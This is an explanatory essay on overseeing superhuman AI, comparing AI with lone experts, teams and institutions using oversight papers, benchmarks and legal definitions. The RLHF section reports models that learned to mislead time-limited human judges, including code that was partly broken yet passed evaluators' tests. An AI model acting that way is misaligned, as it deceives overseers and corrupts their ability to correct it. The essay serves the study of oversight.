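# Lone experts, teams and institutions as yardsticks for overseeing superhuman AI

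## Overseeing an AI that outperforms its overseers

People oversee an AI system when they judge its work and can act on that judgement, for example by rejecting an answer, retraining the system or holding back its release. The *overseer* may be one person, a group or an organisation. Oversight gets harder as AI improves, because overseers must judge more work they could not have produced. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully check unaided.

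How hard it looks to oversee a superhuman AI depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An AI that outperforms any single specialist may still do worse than a group of specialists, or than an organisation that can spend a month on the question. The word "superhuman" doesn't specify which of these the AI outperforms.

### Where human judgement comes in

Much of this oversight takes the form of ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people score or compare the model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse in this process: what the developers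 want (a program that works, say), the rating a person gives, and the reward model's imitation of that rating. In the paper's definitions, the standard for what developers want typically comes from several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to use at scale, while the ratings collected in practice typically come from individuals in a hurry.

Grading models has become a profession, and AI labs hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to grade and teach them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the rate for lawyers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on such workers, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the result.

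People also review actions. A system can ask for approval before doing something risky, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted that it may need to act too often or too fast for people to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that careful human review of every action will cost too much. It describes delegating much of the work to cheaper AI judges during training and AI monitors afterwards, and acknowledges that these will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee.

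### Why it weakens

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that human supervision struggles when an agent works too quickly for anyone to keep up, or in a field that the reviewer does not know well. An organisation can address the first problem by hiring more reviewers or automating the easy cases. More reviewers would help with the second only if a group can see things that its members cannot see alone.

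Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the accuracy of human judges with limited time. They used it to train one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, and the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training barely improved correctness, but approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of programs that the students misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The programming model had learned to write partly broken code that was harder to read but still passed the students' tests, because they wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

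These were small models by 2026 standards, and three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage, so the time limit surely explains some of the weakness. More time may not fix it, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can still give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), call it a tautological challenge to have people monitor systems whose purpose is to improve on human performance. Monitoring gets harder when one or a few people are responsible for many agents.

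The meaning of "scalable oversight" has also shifted from supervising too much work to supervising work that is too hard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated the term with a cleaning robot whose reward would ideally reflect how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which miss a mess under the rug. The problem was how to spread a small amount of careful evaluation over many examples. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the term as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In newer work, the evaluator need not be human either. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable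 Oversight* (2026) describes AI systems that exceed a human "or otherwise weak" evaluator.

### Who is "us"?

Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer hard exam questions, and reading questions under a time limit, with and without help from a fallible chatbot. On each task, one of the five participants, working without the chatbot, scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the reading) and beat the model's best result. The researchers left both high scorers out of the results because the design called for participants who lacked something the model could supply. That was reasonable, but whether the model outperformed people in this experiment depended on which participant it was compared with.

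The main proposals for scalable oversight mostly avoid the question by imagining one judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, have two AI systems argue in front of a human, who picks the winner. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have a human expert split a question into subquestions for copies of the AI, and the AI then learns from the combined answer. They call some tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that a single human can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge an agent's behaviour. If all goes well, their trained system approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, all with the same knowledge and blind spots. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use already trained AI assistants to help a user evaluate the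 next, more capable agent, and limit their scope to aligning a single agent to a single user.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that all three proposals assume one person can judge each piece of a task clearly and correctly. Some studies use more than one judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, tests voting among several human judges of a debate.

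In practice, organisations do the overseeing. Anthropic's published report on its model Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on crowd workers, model evaluations and external testing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes among oversight staff people trained to take over control from an AI, experts who evaluate single outputs, and specialists in technical failures. One person is unlikely to do all these jobs. As far as outsiders can tell, the formal proposals for oversight are not yet in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production. It also found no literature on how human overseers could cope with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research would generate.

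So it helps to fix some terms for the human side. A *yardstick* is the human party with which someone compares an AI when calling it superhuman or hard to oversee. Three yardsticks cover most cases:

- A *lone expert* is one qualified person working without colleagues, under a stated time limit and with stated tools.
- A *team* is several people who work on the same task and can communicate.
- A *tool-assisted institution* is an organisation that combines specialists, software, procedures and time to reach a judgement.

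The time limit and the tools belong in the first definition because they change the result. For example, a reader with three minutes is a different yardstick from the same reader with a free afternoon.

### Doing a task and checking someone else's

The term "superhuman" also doesn't distinguish between doing a task and checking the result. It usually means that the AI does a task, such as writing a program or solving a problem, better than people can. An overseer needs to be able to tell whether a result that someone else produced is right.

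Most oversight proposals assume that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues list this as one of their two assumptions, though only for "many tasks". The usual reason is that producing a solution requires searching for it. Trying a given code on a combination lock takes a second, while finding the right code can take all day. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone who can check solutions can also generate them, by proposing candidates and testing each, so the gap between the two abilities is the work the search takes. It adds that where no exact check exists, as with an essay, the checker can judge quality only approximately. Choosing by that judgment raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

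Irving and colleagues sort tasks into levels by whether people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks directly, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with an unnatural body, but can recognise when these are done well. The paper compares these two levels to P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Scalable oversight is mainly about a further level, where answers have flaws too subtle for a person to detect without help. The boundaries depend on the form of the question as much as on the subject. A novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go, but judging a single move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, requires being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. Leike and colleagues concede that checking the answer to a bare yes-or-no question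 may be no easier than answering it, but they think checking is easier if the user also demands an explanation.

In an extreme case from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody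 had to read the proof through, but as Torres notes, the checks do not explain it. The community knows that the theorem is true but may take far longer to digest the ideas behind the proof.

Few kinds of work come with a checker like that, and elsewhere the evidence that checking is easier is more mixed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning, for instance by deleting an essential step, but left a valid final answer in place so that a grader could not succeed by solving the problem and comparing answers. The 195 human participants, working on school-level problems, solved 80.8% of them and correctly graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions, spending less time on grading than on solving. The nine AI models each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the best of them at grading damaged solutions,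 Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4% correctly, and GPT-5 managed 51.6%. Human and AI scores are only roughly comparable because the two groups did not face identical sets of problems. The gap between solving and grading within each group is more informative, and it is much wider for most of the models than for the humans.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers contrary evidence. When models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would be correct about all the steps that were right, and so would match the solving score without finding any errors. Beating that score requires some ability to find errors, but that ability could be modest.

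### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 hard questions correctly, while a lone expert gets 60 right, a team gets 75, and an institution with a month to work gets 90. The same model is superhuman compared with the lone expert or the team, but not compared with the institution.

The questions that matter for oversight are the 20 that the model got wrong. Suppose each party checks the model in the crudest way, by redoing all the questions and objecting wherever its answer differs. The lone expert gets 40 questions wrong, which could include all 20 of the model's errors or none. The institution gets only ten wrong, so it must know the right answer to at least ten of the 20. The last two columns assume that a party is no more likely to get a question wrong if the model also got it wrong.

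| Yardstick | Own score | Model's errors where it knows the answer: possible range | The same, if mistakes are unrelated | Correct model answers it would wrongly dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone expert | 60 | 0 to 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Team | 75 | 0 to 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Institution | 90 | 10 to 20 | 18 | 8 |

The last column matters because the lone expert would raise at most 20 justified objections and 32 unjustified ones, and a developer who acted on all of them would make the model worse. The expert would probably do even worse than this, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.

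An expert can also check answers without redoing the work, but the scores do not determine how many errors that would catch. The lone expert could catch all 20 errors if every answer came with a proof that a computer could verify, but might catch very few if the model had learned to sound convincing. At the rates that Wen and colleagues found in the reading task above, a reviewer would miss about eight of the 20 errors before training and 13 after it, with the model's score at 80 both times. The *detection rate*, the probability that a reviewer finds a fault that is present, therefore has to be measured separately.

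A group can do or check work better than an individual in several ways. Its members can judge independently and then average or vote, so that unrelated mistakes partly cancel. They can discuss the problem, which gives a member who has found the answer a chance to persuade the rest. Several people can search the same work for faults, each with some chance of finding what the others missed. The group can divide a task so that each part goes to someone who knows it well. It can also hand some of the checking to machines, including other AI systems.

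## What "superhuman" is compared with: one person, a group or everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. "Humans" here could mean individuals or people working together. His 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* was more specific, comparing the machine with the best human brains in practically every field. The essay did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

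The 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now, including existing organisations. As AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, corporations come closer to this form than to the other two, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups.

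### Individuals, experts and large companies

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by percentile. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Skilled adults are those with the relevant skill, so the paper would compare an AI's English prose only with that of people who can write English. It rates narrow and general systems separately, and counts a superhuman general system as artificial superintelligence. Percentiles rank individuals, though, so even a superhuman system might lose to a team.

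Other definitions of AGI use very different yardsticks. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors compare the AI with one "well-educated adult", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets the bar for "full" AGI at top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks. It notes that no human has this kind of intelligence, which it likens to the combined intelligence of large collections of top experts. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

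An AI with expert-level skill in many fields resembles a group of experts more in breadth than in depth. If it matches the best cardiologist at cardiology and the best tax lawyer at tax law, it knows more than any one person, but in each field it is only as good as one expert. Twenty leading cardiologists who criticise each other's diagnoses might still do better at cardiology.

In 2023 OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI systems could exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They used an expert as the yardstick for skill and a company as the yardstick for quantity of work. A million copies of a competent clerk could match a large company's output without producing anything an expert would find hard to check, so the overseers' problem would be the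 volume of work.

### Legal definitions

US bills have mostly compared AI with an unspecified human. A Senate bill of July 2025, S. 2604, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50's summary. Two months later Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, which uses a similar comparison for artificial superintelligence. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, can operate autonomously for long periods, and could modify themselves to get around human control. Apart from the conditions on autonomy and control, this is hard to distinguish from AGI in S. 2604.

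Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the bill's text, applied the term "artificial superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill as introduced seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) both use "exceeds", which suggests that matching human performance no longer counts.

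None of these accounts specifies how many people the comparison involves, how expert they are or how much time they have. If "human" means a typical adult working unaided, the best models of 2026 arguably already count as superhuman, at least on tasks that involve reading and writing. The case is much weaker if it means the best specialists, or a research institute with a year to work.

The bill's second, alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. To pass, the system would have to be able to overcome everyone, including governments and armies. It might manage this with one sufficiently dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, while remaining worse than people at much else.

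Other parts of the bill avoid comparisons with people. According to Stan, the pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's examples include the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes another, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading labs already have. The magazine opposes the bill, but the sponsors' press release also described current models as able to automate research. If Reason is right, the ban would take effect well before anyone had to decide which humans the main definition refers to.

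### Ngo's scheme: how many people, for how long

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) specifies how many people an AI is compared with and how much time they have. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. Some of his examples are below.

| Time for the expert | Tasks at which the AI would need to win |
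|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognising objects, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a deal, developing an app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
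| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo compares the AI with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. Ngo thinks the exact level of expertise probably matters less.

The list stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A reader objected that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. Training is hard to split, since twelve people with a month of surgical training each can't replace one surgeon.

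For groups, Ngo adds a second number, so that a *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Ngo introduced the second number to describe superhuman performance, because t alone doesn't show how far above people a system is on short tasks. For example, the first systems to beat experts who have 100 hours should be far better than any human at one-hour tasks. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

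The switch from "most experts" to "any group" makes the second definition stricter even for a group of one. A system that beats 80% of experts given a day is a 1-day AGI, but it would also have to beat the best of them to be a (1 day, 1)-AGI.

The number of people and the time they have are not interchangeable either. Twelve people working for a month supply as much labour as one person working for a year, and they may find about as many simple mistakes in a large body of code. But if each idea depends on the one before, as in developing a new theory, the twelve may get no further in that month than one of them would alone.

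Several of the yardsticks so far fit on this grid:

| People | Minutes | A month | A year | No time stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The readers and programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiments | Ngo's 1-month AGI | Ngo's 1-year AGI | The "well-educated adult"; the top level in *Levels of AGI* |
| A large organisation | | The institution in the hundred-question example | | OpenAI's corporation |
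| Everyone | | | Ngo's superintelligence | Keep the Future Human's superintelligence |
| Not stated | | | | "Human cognitive performance" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

Most of the definitions fall in the last column, so anyone applying them to a real model has to pick a time limit first.

The grid also suggests how overseers might catch up with an AI. If it outperforms one specialist working for an hour, overseers can use ten specialists, allow a week, or do both. They would have nobody left to add against a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. That limit is only a thought experiment, because nobody knows how to get eight billion people to work on one task, and the result would depend heavily on how they were organised.

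### What the grid leaves out

The scheme doesn't specify the experts' tools. Ngo's examples include looking up facts and editing an image in Photoshop, so the experts evidently have computers. An expert in 2026 may also have an AI assistant. If that assistant is the model under test, the model is being compared partly with itself, and it can only win if the person makes its answers worse. The comparison is still realistic for oversight, because real overseers will use whatever helps. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* similarly counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation.

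Ngo sets aside the AI's computing budget, or how many copies run and for how long. Ngo suggests that a principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that a task needs, but an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need a negligible fraction. In a comment on the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes made a related assumption about the models of 2023, that if GPT-4 couldn't answer a question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and their scores often rise with the amount of computation they use. So an AI's score is now incomplete without a computing budget, much as a human's score is incomplete without a time limit. And if an AI beats a lone expert but costs as much as a team of fifty, the fairer comparison is with the team.

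Byrnes's main objection was that the time an expert takes to answer a question doesn't reflect the work that went into building the tacit knowledge behind the answer. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions built up over decades. Byrnes had spent a month or two working out how to think about an unusual new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After that, Byrnes could immediately list the consequences of a proposed change, such as a less powerful laser, even if nobody had raised it before.

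Ngo replied that the lidar work was a one-month task, and that it's unfair to test an AI on the questions one expert has been studying. That seems right for a general measure of AI ability. But an overseer has good reason to pick the person who has spent years with the system in question. A hospital that checks an AI's treatment plans would want the doctor who knows the patient, and a time limit of ten minutes per plan wouldn't account for what that doctor already knows.

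### Do corporations show that people can oversee superhuman systems?

If "superhuman" means better than any individual, superhuman systems have existed for a long time. Boeing designs airliners that none of its engineers could design alone, and regulators, courts and shareholders keep the company under some control. Some people conclude that society already knows how to oversee things that are smarter than any person. The comparison can also be used to challenge arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts notes that one such argument also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations.

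Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. He grants that aircraft design is such work, but thinks Go is not. In his example, a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have found its strongest player, but the rest of the staff would have added little, and it would have lost to the world champion. In a real chess game, Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large online crowd that chose its moves together. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, which would explain why companies often make plans that a single clever employee could improve on.

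Corporations also lack other advantages that an AI might have. They cannot think faster than their members, whereas an AI could run much faster and in copies that cooperate perfectly. Their rivals and regulators are people who think just as fast and are at least as clever. Their employees have their own interests, and may refuse to take part in something terrible or fear going to prison for it. Much of society's control over companies works through employees, so it might not carry over to an AI, even one no more capable than a company.

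The chess example is weaker than the rest of the case, because the crowd may have gained from cooperating even though it lost to the best player in the world. Most of its members would have lost much sooner alone. The date of the Go example also matters, because in 2016 a company, DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with its program AlphaGo. Whether that made the organisation superhuman at Go depends on whether its software counts as part of it. A commenter on AISafety.info's article argues that enough human-level minds, cleverly organised, could emulate a greater mind, but gives no example of people doing this without such software.

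Yudkowsky's reply counts against the claim that a superintelligence would be no harder to control than a company. It gives much less support to the idea that human institutions would be poor overseers, because much of the checking can be done in parallel. One group of engineers can test an airliner's wings while others examine its engines and software, and no individual could do all of this in a lifetime. Bostrom similarly argues in his book that collective intelligence does best on problems whose parts people can solve and verify separately. No individual oversees Boeing either, so the relevant yardstick for an AI that works on the scale of a company is the kind of institution that oversees companies.

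Such institutions still fail, sometimes in ways that more staff wouldn't prevent. Before the US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the regulator. Extra reviewers could have helped only if they had seen that information and understood how the software, the sensor and the pilots would interact.

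## Measuring people: how team size, time, tools and scoring change the result

To find out whether an AI outperforms people, someone has to give people the same test. The yardstick's score on that test is called a *human baseline*. Whoever runs the test decides who takes part, how many people take part, whether they work alone or in teams, how long they have, which tools they may use and what they earn for doing well. They also decide which score to report. With several people or teams, this could be the average, the best, or the *any-solver score*, which is the share of problems that at least one of them solved.

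Readers of AI papers can rarely tell how researchers made these decisions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much viewing time and the order of image and question affect people's scores. They took 960 questions from ten of these tests, reduced each to a choice between two answers, and put them to 100 people online. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. The question came either before or after the image. People who saw the image briefly and then the question got 66.9% right, where guessing would have given 50%. People who saw the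 question first and had no time limit got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 scored higher than the first of these groups and six scored higher than the second.

Differences in test conditions less extreme than an 80-millisecond glimpse also matter. On V\*, a test that involves finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% in their best condition, even though they had fewer answers to choose from. They probably couldn't see the details, because the images were at most 6.7 inches wide and they couldn't zoom in. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score but far above the new one.

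### The FrontierMath contest

The research group Epoch AI measured teams. Its benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of several hundred very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In March 2025, Epoch AI brought about 40 people to MIT, some of them outstanding undergraduates and others specialists who had or were pursuing a graduate degree. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours for the same 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or contact outsiders. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, promised each participant $150 and offered $10,000 in prizes.

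Seven of the problems were "general" ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, where it thought AI was already far ahead, so it picked problems that needed relatively little background or suited the participants. The AI was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, which was then the strongest system on the benchmark.

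| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teams at the low end | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Teams at the high end | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The AI beat the average team, lost to the best and did much worse than all eight combined. It solved no problem that every team had missed. The differences amount to only a few problems, since each is worth more than four percentage points. Treating the 23 problems as a random sample of similar ones gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 42% for the AI's score. Epoch AI considers the average team's 19% and the AI's 22% roughly equal.

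#### Why the average is too low

None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, so every team faced some problems that nobody on it had the right training for. A team's score therefore reflects which fields its members knew as well as how good they were. Epoch AI would have preferred teams made up only of specialists, but most teams were about half undergraduates.

They were also short of time. A team that tackled the problems together had less than 12 minutes for each. If the members divided the problems among themselves, each problem got a little under an hour of one person's time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took between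 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time.

The contest's scoring may have lowered the average a little further. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and a bonus point for each category in which they solved at least one problem, but the baseline counts each solved problem equally. A team that wanted to win had a reason to spend an hour on one advanced problem instead of two easier ones, even if it solved fewer problems as a result.

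#### Why the any-solver score is too high

Under the any-solver score, people get eight attempts at each problem and the AI gets one. More attempts raise this kind of score even when nobody gets better at the problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 19%, that chance would be 34% for two attempts and 81% for eight.

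Together, the teams reached only 35% because they tended to solve the same problems. The eight teams averaged 4.4 solutions each, or about 35 correct answers in total, but these covered only eight problems. On average, four or five teams solved each of those eight, and no team solved the other 15. A ninth team of the same kind would probably have added very little, though a specialist in a field the teams lacked might have added more.

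Repeated attempts help AI models as well. On the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro solved six in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight, which raises the score from 13% to 17%. A human score that counts every problem solved by at least one person is best compared with an AI score that counts every problem solved in at least one run, ideally with the same number of attempts.

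A bigger difficulty for oversight is that the any-solver score counts a problem as solved if one team got it right, even if the other seven confidently gave wrong answers. Epoch AI could do this because it had the answer key. To hand in a single set of answers, the eight teams would have had to work out whom to believe. Where a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof that a computer can check, a group can get close to its any-solver score. Otherwise that score is only an upper limit on what the group could achieve by choosing among its members' answers.

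Epoch AI concluded that human performance in the contest was between the two measures, at around 20–30%. It then tried to estimate a baseline for the whole benchmark, where 40% of the problems are research-level, against 70% in the contest. Reweighting the results for this difference gave about 30% for the average team and 52% for the any-solver score. The same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the easier problems in the contest were unusually easy for their level. If they were unusually easy for people too, its estimate of 30–50% for humans on the whole benchmark is probably too high.

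### FrontierMath in late 2026

AI has since passed all of these baselines. By October 2025, AI models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, though in far more than eight attempts, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, alone scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, which the contest had drawn on, and 38% on the harder Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

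In June 2026, between those two results, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The 2025 contest came before the corrections, so some of its 23 problems may have been faulty, and a team with a correct solution may have received no credit. The errors also show that even the strongest yardstick can fail, since specialists wrote these problems without the contest's time limit and other experts vetted them.

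Newer tests use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other AI systems solved none.

The human any-solver score on this test is zero by design. An AI that solves one of the problems has therefore succeeded where everyone who tried had failed, however many they were and however long they spent. This doesn't mean the AI is better than mathematicians in general, because the test leaves out the many Erdős problems that people have already solved. An AI would also score zero on a test made up only of problems it had failed.

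### Generalist doctors and a simulated panel

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 compared doctors with MAI-DxO on difficult diagnoses. MAI-DxO is an AI system that decides step by step what to ask a patient and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Generalist doctors managed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

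*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings they ask for. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, the model makes up a plausible result. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation like this can't establish what would happen to patients.

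The doctors in the 2025 version were 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, and they scored 20%. They had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues and could not refer a patient to a specialist, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Few doctors work under those restrictions, and in the 2026 study, reference materials alone raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points.

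The AI, meanwhile, was set up to imitate a team. In Nori and colleagues' version, one language model plays five doctors who discuss the case. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work for consistency. This simulated panel explains little of the AI's lead over the individuals Microsoft compared it with. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with it, or 85.5% when the researchers configured the system for maximum accuracy. The panel's main benefit for o3 was to cut the cost of the tests it ordered from $7,850 to $2,397 per case. It raised other models' accuracy more, by an average of 11 percentage points.

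The choice of doctors is a more serious problem. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. We don't know what a panel of specialists would have scored.

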